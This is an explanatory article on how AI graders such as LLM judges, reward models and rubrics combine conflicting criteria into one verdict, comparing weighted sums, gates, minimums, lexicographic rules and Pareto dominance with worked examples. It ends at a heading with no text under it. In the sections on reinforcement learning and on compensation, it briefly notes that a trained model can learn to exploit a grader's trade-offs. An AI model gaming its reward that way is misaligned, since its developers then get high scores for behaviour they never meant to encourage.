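# How AI graders combine conflicting criteria into a single verdict

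## What AI graders do and where criteria get combined

An AI grader is an AI system that scores or ranks responses, usually ones written by a language model. Developers use graders because many tasks have no answer key. A simple program can check a sum or run code, but it can't check whether medical advice is sound, complete and kindly put. Such advice can be strong on one of these qualities and weak on another, yet the grader returns one score or picks one winner. At some point before the verdict, an aggregation rule combines the assessments of the separate qualities into one.

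### LLM judges, reward models and rubrics

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the type of system behind ChatGPT, prompted to score a response or choose between responses. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces an influential judge prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The prompt instructs the model to judge impartially and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model must disregard the length and order of the answers, and end with a code for assistant A, assistant B or a tie. The prompt gives no guidance for cases where the six qualities favor different answers.

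A reward model gives a response a single number. Developers train it on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled to show which one a person (or another model) preferred. They usually take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number, and train it until the preferred response in each pair tends to score higher. In the standard design, as Lambert explains, only the difference between two scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Nobody has to write down any criteria. If the people who labelled the pairs cared more about accuracy than warmth, the model has to learn that from their choices.

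A rubric is a list of criteria, with or without weights, for grading a response. The idea comes from education. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models by four properties: the criteria are in plain language, are explicitly related to one another, divide into independent units, and can be checked independently. It also sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the assessment. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgment, an analytic rubric gives a score for each dimension, and an atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a statement that is either true or false of the response.

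Lambert prints a rubric for a prompt in which a museum curator wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibit on ancient mysteries. Five of its ten items are tagged "hard rule", including that the response includes exactly five artifacts and that each comes from a different culture and period. The other five are tagged "principle" and cover qualities such as clear organisation, engaging language and the absence of needless detail. The tags show which items have priority, but not how many satisfied principles, if any, could make up for one broken hard rule.

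A criterion score is the grader's assessment on a single criterion. It can be a pass or a fail, a level on a scale, or, when the grader compares two responses, the difference between them on that criterion.

### Scoring one response and comparing two

In single-response grading, also called pointwise scoring, the grader sees one response and returns a score. In pairwise grading, it sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines the pairwise task as a function that takes an instruction and two responses and returns one of the responses. This definition excludes ties, though many judge prompts allow them. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how well LLM judges mark students' mathematics, associates pairwise grading with collecting preference data and single-response grading with tasks that need an absolute standard. For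 example, a student's proof needs a mark even when there is no other proof to compare it with.

The same model can behave quite differently when it scores responses than when it compares them directly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a judge that used only about 20 distinct scores, so 67% of response pairs tied. The researchers then tested GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs in both formats. Scoring from 0 to 100 often produced ties, while direct comparison almost always produced a winner, even though the prompt allowed ties. Direct comparison recovered information that the coarse scores had hidden, but the paper also cites work in which comparative formats amplified a grader's biases.

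The format matters for rubrics too. *CriterAlign* (2026) tested graders on predicting which of two pieces of code people preferred. A method that scored each response alone on every criterion and then compared the totals was right 47.5% of the time with equal weights, and 49.6% with weights assigned by a language model. Another rubric method, which the researchers adapted to compare the two responses criterion by criterion, reached 61.8%. The two methods differ in more than format, so format may not explain the whole gap. With fixed weights, subtracting one weighted total from the other gives the same result as weighting and adding the differences on each criterion. If comparison itself helps, it must therefore do so by changing the criterion scores.

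### What the verdicts are for

AI graders are most visible in benchmarks. *LifeSearch* (2026), which tests AI research agents on everyday and work tasks, has an LLM judge mark each agent's report pass or fail on every rubric item, then combines the marks into a score. Developers also use graders to select training data. In rejection sampling, as Lambert describes it, a model writes several candidate responses, a reward model filters them, and the developers train on the ones that remain.

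The third use is reinforcement learning. A model writes responses, a grader gives each one a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with high rewards become more likely. Over many rounds, the model increasingly produces whatever the grader scores highly, including things its developers never meant to encourage.

One rubric can do several of these jobs. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compute a rubric score between 0 and 1 and use it unchanged both to predict which of two responses people prefer and as the reward in training. *Rubricon* (2026) also treats rubrics as both evaluation tools and a source of rewards. A questionable trade-off that puts some systems in the wrong order in a benchmark can, in a reward, shape how a model answers everyone who uses it.

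### From prompt to verdict

Suppose a user asks why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains, and a model replies, "Because water boils at a lower temperature up there." The reply is correct but curt. The rubric for this prompt has three criteria: the response contains no factual error, explains both the cause and what the cook should do about it, and has a friendly tone.

The grader then checks the answer against the criteria. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software that calls the judge separately for each criterion, so that a good or bad impression on one is less likely to affect its scores on the others. With three judges and ten criteria, that makes 30 calls per response. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark built on real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, saves money by putting the whole list into one call, and the judge returns a yes or no for each item. Either way, the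 pasta answer gets one score per criterion: pass, fail, fail.

Someone has to choose the aggregation rule at this point, because the list alone doesn't determine whether the answer is good, mediocre or bad. That depends on how much an accurate sentence counts relative to an explanation and a friendly tone, which a person either sets in a formula or leaves to the judge.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave the two options the names that researchers now use. In explicit aggregation, the judge assesses each criterion independently and a stated formula combines the results. Theirs is a normalised weighted sum:

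$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ the response, $k$ the number of criteria and $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$. The term $c_j$ equals 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length or in weights. In their experiments Gunjal and colleagues set the weight at 1.0 for criteria labelled essential, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. If accuracy is essential, the explanation important and the tone optional, the curt answer scores

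$$\frac{1.0 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0}{1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3} = 0.50$$

In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the prompt, the response and all the criteria with their labels, and returns a single overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 10, which they converted to a number between 0 and 1. They instructed the judge to "consider all rubrics holistically", giving a lower score to a response that violates several criteria and a higher score to one that satisfies all of them. The model decides how to score responses between those two cases. Nobody has to tune weights by hand, and in their training runs the implicit version did better overall. However, the rule for combining the criteria isn't written down and can only be inferred from the judge's ratings.

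Benchmarks also differ in where they combine criteria. *Prosa* computes its scores from separate yes or no answers. It contrasts this with WildBench, another chat benchmark, whose judge uses a checklist as guidance but gives a single score from 1 to 10. We therefore can't infer much about how a grader combines criteria just because its prompt includes a rubric.

Explicit aggregation also requires decisions beyond the choice of weights. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) separates the weights, which scale each criterion's contribution, from the aggregation method, which determines how each score enters the sum. For instance, a method might count a criterion as either met or unmet, or use the judge's estimated probability that the response meets it. The user must also decide how to handle missing information. Rao and Callison-Burch's software lets a judge answer that it cannot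 assess a criterion, and the user chooses whether to skip it, give it zero, give it partial credit or treat it as a fail. Skipping it takes its weight out of the denominator, so the remaining criteria count for more.

Benchmarks also need a rule for combining results from single responses into an overall score. *LifeSearch* scores each task separately and then averages the scores, so every task counts equally. *Prosa* pools the yes or no answers from all questions, so a question with twenty criteria has twice the influence of a question with ten. Weighted sums are also only one way to combine criteria. Other rules let one failed criterion override the rest, or apply the criteria strictly in order of importance.

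### Conflicts

Suppose a second model answers the pasta question with a warm greeting, an explanation that air pressure falls with altitude and lowers the boiling point, and a recommendation to cook the pasta a few minutes longer. Its answer also gives the boiling point of water at 1,500 metres as 80°C, when it is actually about 95°C.

| Criterion | Weight | Curt, correct answer | Friendly, complete answer with an error |
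|---|---|---|---|
| No factual error | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains the cause and what to do | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Friendly tone | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A comparison like this one is a conflict, meaning that each response is better than the other on at least one criterion. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) express this with criterion differences, which are positive where the first response is better, negative where the second is better and zero where they are equal. The pasta answers have the differences +1, −1 and −1, and the mixed signs make the comparison a conflict. If the two negative differences were zero or positive, every weighted sum with positive weights would favour the first response. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, uses much the same notion and looks for cases where two criteria favour different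 responses.

Conflicts between criteria are easy to find. *CriterAlign* gives the examples of code that is more correct but less concise than its rival, and a program that looks better but lacks an interaction the user required. Rao and Callison-Burch built conflicts into CHARM-100, their set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, such as text that is factually wrong but reads naturally. A grader that scores every criterion from one overall impression will get some of these scores wrong.

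With weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 the two pasta answers tie, and small changes to the weights break the tie in either direction. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write their medical rubrics and told it to give essential criteria a weight of 5, important ones 3 or 4, and optional ones 1 or 2. With weights of 5, 3 and 1 the curt answer wins by 0.56 to 0.44, but with 5, 4 and 2 the friendly answer with the error wins by 0.55 to 0.45. Both sets of weights follow those instructions and rank the criteria in the same order.

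The tie also means that someone who sees only the score of 0.50 cannot tell whether the response was accurate but unhelpful or helpful but wrong, and so cannot tell whether it needs to say more or correct what it said. Longer rubrics make this worse. With ten equally weighted criteria, 252 combinations of passes and fails produce a score of 0.50. This matters in training because the method that Fu and colleagues use compares each reward with the average for that prompt, so it equally reinforces two responses to the same prompt that have the same reward.

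Explicit aggregation at least lets the grader's owner keep the criterion scores. Fu and colleagues argue in favour of rubrics that each part of the total belongs to a named criterion, so an auditor can trace where the number came from. A reward model's output has no such parts, and neither does an implicit rating. A judge can write an explanation next to its rating, but Rao and Callison-Burch caution that such explanations are rationalisations after the fact and no replacement for human review. If an implicit judge gave the curt answer a 4 and the friendly one a 7, an auditor couldn't tell from the ratings whether the judge missed the wrong boiling point or noticed it and decided that the explanation and the tone outweighed it.

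## Rules for turning several scores into one verdict

Decision theorists compared rules for combining criteria long before language models became graders. MacCrimmon's *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives* (1968), a survey for the RAND Corporation, applied the main rules to a choice between weapon systems that differed in range, accuracy, explosive yield and other attributes. Most of the rules in today's AI graders appear in that survey or closely resemble one that does.

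Suppose a grader has scored three responses to the same prompt on four criteria, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

| Response | Correctness | Safety | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

A is fully correct but weak elsewhere, B is passable at everything, and C is thorough and clear but only half correct. In the formulas below, $s_j$ is a response's score on criterion $j$, $w_j$ is that criterion's weight, $K$ is the number of criteria and $V$ is the overall score.

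The rules differ most in how compensatory they are, meaning how far strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another.

### Weighted sums

Gunjal and colleagues applied the weighted sum to pass/fail scores. For graded scores $s_j$ and non-negative weights $w_j$ that add up to 1, the sum is $V = \sum_j w_j s_j$. With equal weights, this is the ordinary mean, which gives A 0.55, B 0.60 and C 0.70, so C wins.

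A weighted sum is fully compensatory, and the rate at which one criterion offsets another never changes. If safety has twice the weight of clarity, a gain of 0.2 on clarity always makes up for a loss of 0.1 on safety, whether the response was nearly perfect or dangerous to begin with. The only limit is that scores stop at 1, so a response that already scores high on clarity may not be able to gain enough there to offset a loss on safety.

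The weights can make any of the three responses win. If correctness has more than about 42% of the weight and the other criteria share the rest equally, A wins. If safety has more than half and the others share the rest, B wins. In *LifeSearch*, human annotators set the weights. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System*, use the Analytic Hierarchy Process, an older technique that calculates weights from ratios such as "correctness matters three times as much as clarity". They take the ratios from data instead of opinion, giving a criterion more weight if its scores differ more between highly rated and poorly rated texts. A safety criterion that almost every text passes would get little weight this way, even if the rare failures are serious.

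Some rubrics also include penalties, which are criteria with negative weights for things a response should avoid. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula, which divides the weighted sum by the total of the positive weights and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Because of the clipping, every response whose penalties exceed its credits scores 0, regardless of how many rules it broke.

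### Counting criteria

A majority rule compares two responses, $y$ and $y'$, and picks the one that is better on more criteria:

$$M(y,y') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \operatorname{sign}\big(s_j(y) - s_j(y')\big)$$

If $M$ is positive, $y$ wins, and if $M$ is zero, the two tie. In the example, B and C each beat A on three of the four criteria, and they tie with each other at two each. The rule is compensatory in a crude way. The size of a lead doesn't matter, so two tiny leads outweigh one enormous one.

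On pass/fail criteria, a majority rule and an equally weighted sum give the same verdict. Each difference is +1, 0 or −1, so taking its sign changes nothing, and $M$ is the number of criteria $y$ passes minus the number $y'$ passes. The difference between their equally weighted scores is $M$ divided by $K$. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), existing rubric-based judges typically use pass/fail criteria with equal weights of $1/K$. If such a rubric has two items on style and one on accuracy, a response that passes only the style items beats one that passes only the accuracy item. LLM judges can also behave this way without any formula. Pan and colleagues found that when their rubric didn't support a judge's pick, the judge had picked the response that was better on more criteria.

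Some methods turn each graded score into a pass or fail, then count the passes. The choice of cutoff can change the winner. At 0.6, B passes all four criteria and wins, but at 0.7 it passes none, and C wins with two. Counting passes also produces many ties, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* points out.

### The minimum and the geometric mean

The minimum rule scores a response by its worst criterion:

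$$V = \min_j s_j$$

B wins with 0.6, against 0.4 for C and 0.3 for A. High scores can't make up for a low one, so C would still get 0.4 because of safety even if its correctness rose to 1.0. MacCrimmon calls this rule maximin and compares it to judging a chain by its weakest link. He thinks it suits chains, where every link does the same job, much better than decisions in general, because it ignores all but one score per option. The rule also requires the criteria to share a common scale. B's win over C, for example, assumes that 0.6 on completeness is better than 0.4 on safety.

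The geometric mean falls between the minimum and the weighted sum:

$$V = \prod_{j=1}^{K} s_j^{\,w_j}, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j = 1$$

With four equal weights, the geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the scores, which gives A 0.49, B 0.60 and C 0.65. C wins again, but scores now compensate for each other by ratio. Halving one score cancels out doubling another of equal weight, so a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the result as much as a fall from 0.6 to 0.3. The lower a score gets, the harder it is to make up for, and a single zero makes the result zero. If C's safety score dropped from 0.4 to 0.2, C would still win on the ordinary mean, with 0.65, but its geometric mean would fall to 0.55 and B would win.

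MacCrimmon uses the name "effectiveness index" for multiplicative and other non-additive formulas. He grants that they can represent attributes that are only valuable together, which a sum can't. People find it much harder, though, to choose a sensible formula of this kind than to choose weights.

### Gates

A gate is a condition that a response must meet before its other scores count. With a gate on correctness ($s_1$) at a threshold $\tau$, the rule is

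$$V = \begin{cases} \sum_j w_j s_j & \text{if } s_1 \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 0.6$ and equal weights, C gets 0, A gets 0.55 and B wins with 0.60. Nothing can make up for failing the gate, but above the threshold high scores can offset low ones as in any weighted sum, and correctness can even offset poor safety.

The threshold alone can determine which response wins. In the example, C wins if the threshold is 0.5 or lower, B wins if it is above 0.5 and up to 0.6, and A wins if it is above 0.6, because A is then the only response left.

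Real gates are often more elaborate. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, divide criteria into essential and additional ones. A response gets zero if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more of them. Otherwise it gets the weighted sum of all its scores. Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, also allow a cap, which limits the final score without setting it to zero. For example, a grader can combine factuality and completeness, then cap the result if the response is unsafe. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a smaller-scale gate called conjunctive grouping, in which several criteria earn credit only if the response meets all of them.

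Scoring responses that fail the gate needs some care. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, tried a rule for scoring steps of reasoning on seven criteria. A step gets the weighted mean of all seven if its logic and factuality both reach 0.5, and otherwise it gets the lower of those two scores. This keeps failing steps in some order, but it can lower a step's score when logic and factuality improve and no other criterion gets worse. For example, if the other five scores are all about 0.3, raising logic and factuality from 0.49 to 0.50 lowers the step's score from 0.49 to about 0.38 with the published weights.

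### Lexicographic order and Pareto dominance

A lexicographic rule ranks the criteria by importance and compares responses on the most important one. Only if they tie does it go on to the next, just as a dictionary compares the second letters of two words only when the first letters match. Formally, $y$ beats $y'$ if

$$s_j(y) > s_j(y') \ \text{ at the first } j \text{ where } s_j(y) \ne s_j(y')$$

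When correctness is ranked first, A wins, and its low safety score is never considered. A higher score on a less important criterion cannot make up for a lower score on a more important one. But the rule requires only a ranking of the criteria, as MacCrimmon notes, with no numerical weights or common scale.

Pareto dominance needs even less, since nobody has to rank the criteria. It names $y$ the winner over $y'$ only if

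$$s_j(y) \ge s_j(y') \text{ for every } j, \quad \text{and} \quad s_j(y) > s_j(y') \text{ for at least one } j$$

In the example, the criteria conflict on every pair of responses, so no response wins. A grader that follows this rule must then defer, for instance by declaring the pair undecided or sending it to a person. Chen, Mu and colleagues have users choose in advance whether a pair with final scores too close to separate should produce a tie, an abstention or a forced choice. The same options would also work for conflicts.

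Dominance rarely settles which option is better, as Keeney and Raiffa (1993) point out in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, and it does so less often as rubrics grow. If two responses each pass every criterion with probability one half, independently, one dominates the other in about 51% of pairs when there are four criteria and in only 11% when there are ten. Real criteria are often positively correlated, which makes dominance more common than these figures suggest, but it still becomes rarer as criteria are added.

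The results for the three responses are as follows:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | C |
| Majority of criteria | loses to B and C | ties with C | ties with B | B and C tie |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.65 | C |
| Correctness gate at 0.6, then mean | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0 | B |
| Lexicographic, correctness first | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
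| Pareto dominance | – | – | – | none |

### Why different rules can look the same

Someone who sees only a grader's verdicts may be unable to tell which rule produced them. For example, a grader might score responses by adding up weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 for four pass/fail criteria. A response that passes only the first criterion scores 8, and one that passes only the other three scores 7. Each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights after it, so when two responses differ, the one that passes the first criterion on which they differ always wins. Any weights with this property give the same verdict as a lexicographic rule on every pair of responses.

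So a weighted sum, the standard example of a compensatory rule, can allow no compensation at all. It can also act much like a gate. With pass/fail criteria and weights of 4, 1, 1 and 1, every response that passes the first criterion beats every response that fails it, just as it would with a gate. The two rules differ only when both responses fail the first criterion, because the gate gives them both zero while the weighted sum still ranks them. On pass/fail criteria, the minimum and the geometric mean always give the same score, which is 1 for a response that passes everything and 0 for any other.

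Graded scores can separate these rules, but only in cases where a response has a small lead on the important criterion and large deficits on the others. Under weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the three example responses score 10.5, 9.0 and 8.5, which is the same order the lexicographic rule gives, with A first. If B's correctness rises from 0.6 to 0.9, its weighted score rises to 11.4 and it overtakes A, while the lexicographic rule still picks A because A's correctness is 1.0.

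Steeper weights can restore the match if scores come in fixed steps. With steps of 0.1, weights of 1331, 121, 11 and 1 are enough. If scores can take any value between 0 and 1, no finite weights work, because a small enough lead on the first criterion will always be outweighed by a deficit of 1 on the second.

A weighted sum also can't reproduce every verdict. Suppose three responses score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two criteria. The third wins if each response is judged by its lower score. Under a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1, the third always gets 0.45, while at least one of the others gets 0.5 or more. If a grader reliably picks balanced responses like the third in such cases, it isn't using a weighted sum of those scores.

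### The case for compensation

Keeney and Raiffa treat a choice between conflicting objectives as a question of how much of one objective the decision maker would give up for a fixed improvement in another. Bell, Keeney and Raiffa (1977), in *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions*, wrote that there is "no magic formula" for answering it. Non-compensatory rules also imply an answer. A lexicographic rule that puts correctness first implies that no improvement in safety is worth even the smallest loss of correctness. Few people would accept that if asked directly, and this is the main reason to prefer a rule that lets criteria compensate for one another.

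The other argument is that simple sums work well in practice. Dawes's 1979 review, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, collected studies in which people and formulas used the same information to predict an outcome. In one, an admissions committee's ratings of psychology graduate students correlated at 0.19 with the ratings that faculty later gave them, although that figure rests on only 23 students. A formula with weights fitted to past data reached 0.38 on new students. Adding up test scores, grades and the selectivity of each student's college, with equal weights, reached 0.48. The researchers had to standardise the three measures first because they were on different scales; Dawes calls adding such raw scores nonsensical.

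Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining what they find. In a study of Hodgkin's disease that he cites, doctors rated several features of biopsies and then judged the overall severity. The overall judgments didn't predict how long the 193 patients survived, but a formula using the doctors' ratings of the features did. This supports scoring criteria separately and adding up the scores, at least when the judges are human.

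Equal weights do well, he argues, because the exact weights hardly matter as long as each has the right sign. If $X$ and $Y$ are standardised and uncorrelated, the totals $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of 0.80, even though their weights are reversed. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found something similar for LLM judges. When the criteria and the judgments on them were held fixed, neither a different weighting scheme nor a hierarchical way of combining scores consistently improved the results. The paper concludes that rubric quality depends more on how people design the criteria than on how their scores are combined. It compared only ways of weighting and grouping scores, so it doesn't show how well a gate or a minimum would have worked.

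There is a catch, and it matters for conflicts. Dawes limits his claim to predictors that aren't negatively correlated. If the correlation between $X$ and $Y$ is $r$, the correlation between the two totals is

$$\frac{4 + 5r}{5 + 4r}$$

The correlation between the scores from the two sets of weights falls to 0.50 at $r = -0.5$ and to zero at $r = -0.8$. The choice of weights therefore matters most when the criteria favor different responses, which is when the grader needs a rule, and least when one response is better on every criterion.

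Equal weights can still be a reasonable compromise when people disagree. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should carry. Researchers asked policymakers which qualities mattered to them, had ballistics experts rate the bullets on those qualities, and proposed equal weights because the policymakers couldn't agree on any others. Equal weights picked a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use, and everyone accepted it. Dawes notes that only eight of the bullets were undominated, so any sensible weights would have picked one of those eight.

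### The case against compensation

Adding scores assumes that a given score on one criterion adds the same amount to the total whatever the other scores are. MacCrimmon's example is a missile with a huge warhead and very poor accuracy. In his weighted sum it scores 2.05, about half the 4.05 of a missile that is excellent on both. But a missile that can't hit its target may be worth almost nothing. He calls additive weighting powerful when attributes are independent, but complains that the people who use it seldom check whether they are.

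Responses from language models have the same problem. A clear explanation is valuable if the answer is right but can do harm if it is wrong, because it makes the error more convincing. A sum gives the explanation the same credit either way. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* raises the related objection that a response can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost points on easier ones. Yu and colleagues use their gate because a plain sum treats all gains as "mutually compensatory". When the score is a training reward, a model can learn to exploit these trade-offs.

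Dawes's evidence doesn't really address this, because a correlation measures how well a formula ranks people or responses overall. A rule can have an excellent correlation and still go badly wrong in one case out of a thousand, and gates are meant for those cases.

Direct evidence that non-compensatory rules give better verdicts is harder to find. Zhang and colleagues tested one such rule on 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several documents. They let an LLM judge overrule the most common answer among several candidates only if the judge's choice appeared word for word in the documents and the common answer didn't. The judge's preference could rank answers with equal support but couldn't make up for missing support. This rule gave exact answers to 17.3% of the questions, against 15.7% when the judge simply chose. The difference is five questions, and it may not come from the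 aggregation rule alone, because the method could also return a newly derived answer when neither of the others had support.

### Small leads and thresholds

Under a strict lexicographic rule, even a trivial lead on the first criterion outweighs all the others. If one response scores 0.81 on correctness and another scores 0.80, the first wins even if it is unsafe, incomplete and unreadable. A grader's scores are also noisy, so a lead of 0.01 may not be real.

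The usual reply is to ignore leads that are too small to matter. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, gives the example of an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ tests aren't perfectly reliable. If two candidates' IQ scores differ by more than three points, the employer chooses the higher scorer. Otherwise the employer treats them as equally intelligent and chooses the more experienced one. Under this kind of rule, called a lexicographic semiorder, one option is better than another if it ranks higher on the first criterion that distinguishes them, "by an amount exceeding a fixed threshold" (Manzini and Mariotti, 2012, *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*).

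Thresholds bring a problem of their own. Suppose a grader looks at correctness first, ignores differences of 0.15 or less, and then looks at safety:

| Response | Correctness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| R | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Q beats P on safety because their correctness scores are too close to separate them, and R beats Q for the same reason. But P beats R because a lead of 0.2 on correctness is big enough to count. The preferences form a cycle, so no response is best. If a developer picks a winner by knockout, the result depends on which two responses are compared first.

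Tversky showed that people can have such circular preferences. He offered 18 students gambles in which slightly more money came with slightly worse odds, and selected eight whose early choices suggested a threshold. Over five further sessions, six of the eight had circular preferences. They chose the larger prize when two gambles were close and the better odds when they were far apart. Most students were almost certain that their choices had been consistent.

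Researchers disagree about how common circular preferences are. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and argued that unambiguous evidence of such preferences was lacking. Birnbaum (2010) found in four studies that most people combine attributes instead of taking them one at a time, and that very few show the circles that a threshold rule predicts. Tversky thought that a non-compensatory rule was probably too restrictive in many settings.

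He also proved that circles don't require a threshold. Consider any rule that compares two options criterion by criterion, passes each difference through some increasing function, and adds up the results:

$$y \text{ beats } y' \ \text{ if } \ \sum_{j=1}^{K} \phi_j\big(s_j(y) - s_j(y')\big) > 0$$

Here $\phi_j$ determines how much a difference of a given size counts, and a lead counts for a response as much as an equal deficit counts against it. With three or more criteria, the rule avoids circles only if every $\phi_j$ is a straight line, which makes the rule a weighted sum. A pairwise grader that gives large differences more than proportional weight can therefore produce circles, even though it uses every criterion and lets strength on any of them make up for weakness on others. The majority rule, which ignores the size of differences, can also produce them. If three responses score (0.9,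 0.6, 0.3), (0.6, 0.3, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.9, 0.6), each beats the next on two of the three criteria, and the last beats the first in the same way.

A rule that gives every response its own overall score can't produce circles, because numbers have a fixed order. Rounding correctness into bands before applying the lexicographic rule, for example by treating all scores from 0.8 up to 0.9 as equal, avoids circles and keeps some tolerance for noise. But a trivial lead in correctness still decides the verdict at the edge of a band, where 0.80 beats 0.79 regardless of the other criteria.

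## When a rubric leaves the winner undecided

Many rubrics list criteria without a rule for combining them. A grader can then score every criterion correctly and still have no basis for naming a winner, because the winner depends on an unspecified trade-off. Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who asks, "How can I get to campus?" One response suggests walking, which is free, or taking the bus, which is faster for longer trips. The other gives a single short recommendation.

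| Criterion | Two options | One recommendation | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Under weighting 1, the response with two options wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Under weighting 2, it loses by the same margin. Both weightings are consistent with the rubric, so reading the responses more carefully wouldn't determine the winner. Neither would counting criteria, since each response passes two.

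### Which winners a rubric supports

A weighting is admissible if the rubric permits it. Let $x_k$ be the difference between two responses on criterion $k$, positive where the first response is better, and let $\mathcal{W}$ be the set of admissible weightings. The overall score difference depends on which weighting in $\mathcal{W}$ the grader uses, and its lowest and highest possible values are

$$\underline{u} = \min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \sum_k w_k x_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \overline{u} = \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \sum_k w_k x_k$$

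Pan and colleagues say a response has specification support if every admissible weighting picks it as the winner. The first response has this support if $\underline{u}$ is above zero, and the second has it if $\overline{u}$ is below zero. In the campus example, the difference can be anything from −0.40 to +0.40, so neither response has support.

A rubric can determine a winner without giving exact weights. Subtracting the friendly, incorrect pasta answer's scores from the curt, correct one's gives +1 on accuracy, −1 on explanation and −1 on tone. Since the weights add up to 1, the overall difference is twice the weight of accuracy, minus 1. If the rubric only ranks accuracy first, explanation second and tone third, accuracy could have anywhere from a third of the weight to all of it. The difference then ranges from −0.33 to +1, so either answer could win. If the rubric also gives accuracy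 at least 60% of the weight, the difference is at least +0.20, and the curt answer wins whatever the exact weights are.

The idea comes from operations research. In *Ordinal regression revisited*, Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008) call a preference "necessary" if it holds under every scoring function consistent with the decision maker's statements, and "possible" if it holds under at least one. When the decision maker has specified only the criteria, the only necessary preferences come from dominance, and they observe that most pairs of options are then often incomparable. Each further statement can add necessary preferences. Narrowing the admissible weights this way can settle open cases, but it never reverses a winner that all the previously admissible weights supported.

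If a rubric can give a criterion zero weight, a response that is better on that criterion and equal on the rest might not be better overall. Rubrics therefore need to give every criterion some weight to support every winner that Pareto dominance picks. If that is the only requirement, the supported winners are exactly the dominant ones, and the winner is undecided whenever criteria conflict.

An open conflict is different from a tie. Two responses with identical criterion scores tie under every weighting, but the campus responses tie only under some, so a decision about the weights would separate them. A grader that can answer only "A", "B" or "tie" can't report this difference.

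The definition assumes the grader adds up weighted scores. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that vetoes and lexicographic priorities need separate treatment. For example, if a rubric disqualifies any response with a factual error, the curt pasta answer wins without any weights.

### How often criteria conflict

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o compare pairs of responses from two safety preference datasets used to train chatbots. It judged each pair on 21 principles, one at a time, and could report no preference. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses. In the rest, the principles either agreed or produced no preference. The researchers expect that adding principles would leave fewer pairs without guidance but create more conflicts.

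Buyl and colleagues call the freedom to settle such cases "alignment discretion" and compare it to the discretion of judges. Courts build up precedents case by case, which gives others time to review and correct them, whereas a trained model can repeat the same unexamined choice across millions of conversations. Even when the principles agreed, the human labels went against them in about 29% of such pairs in one dataset and 14% in the other, although some of those cases may be mistakes by GPT-4o. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) concludes from these results that the principles people write down can differ considerably from the ones they enforce.

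A simple ranking of the criteria settled only 496 (37%) of the 1,345 conflicts that Pan and colleagues generated. The ranking gave correctness at least as much weight as completeness, and completeness at least as much as any other criterion.

### Silent value completion

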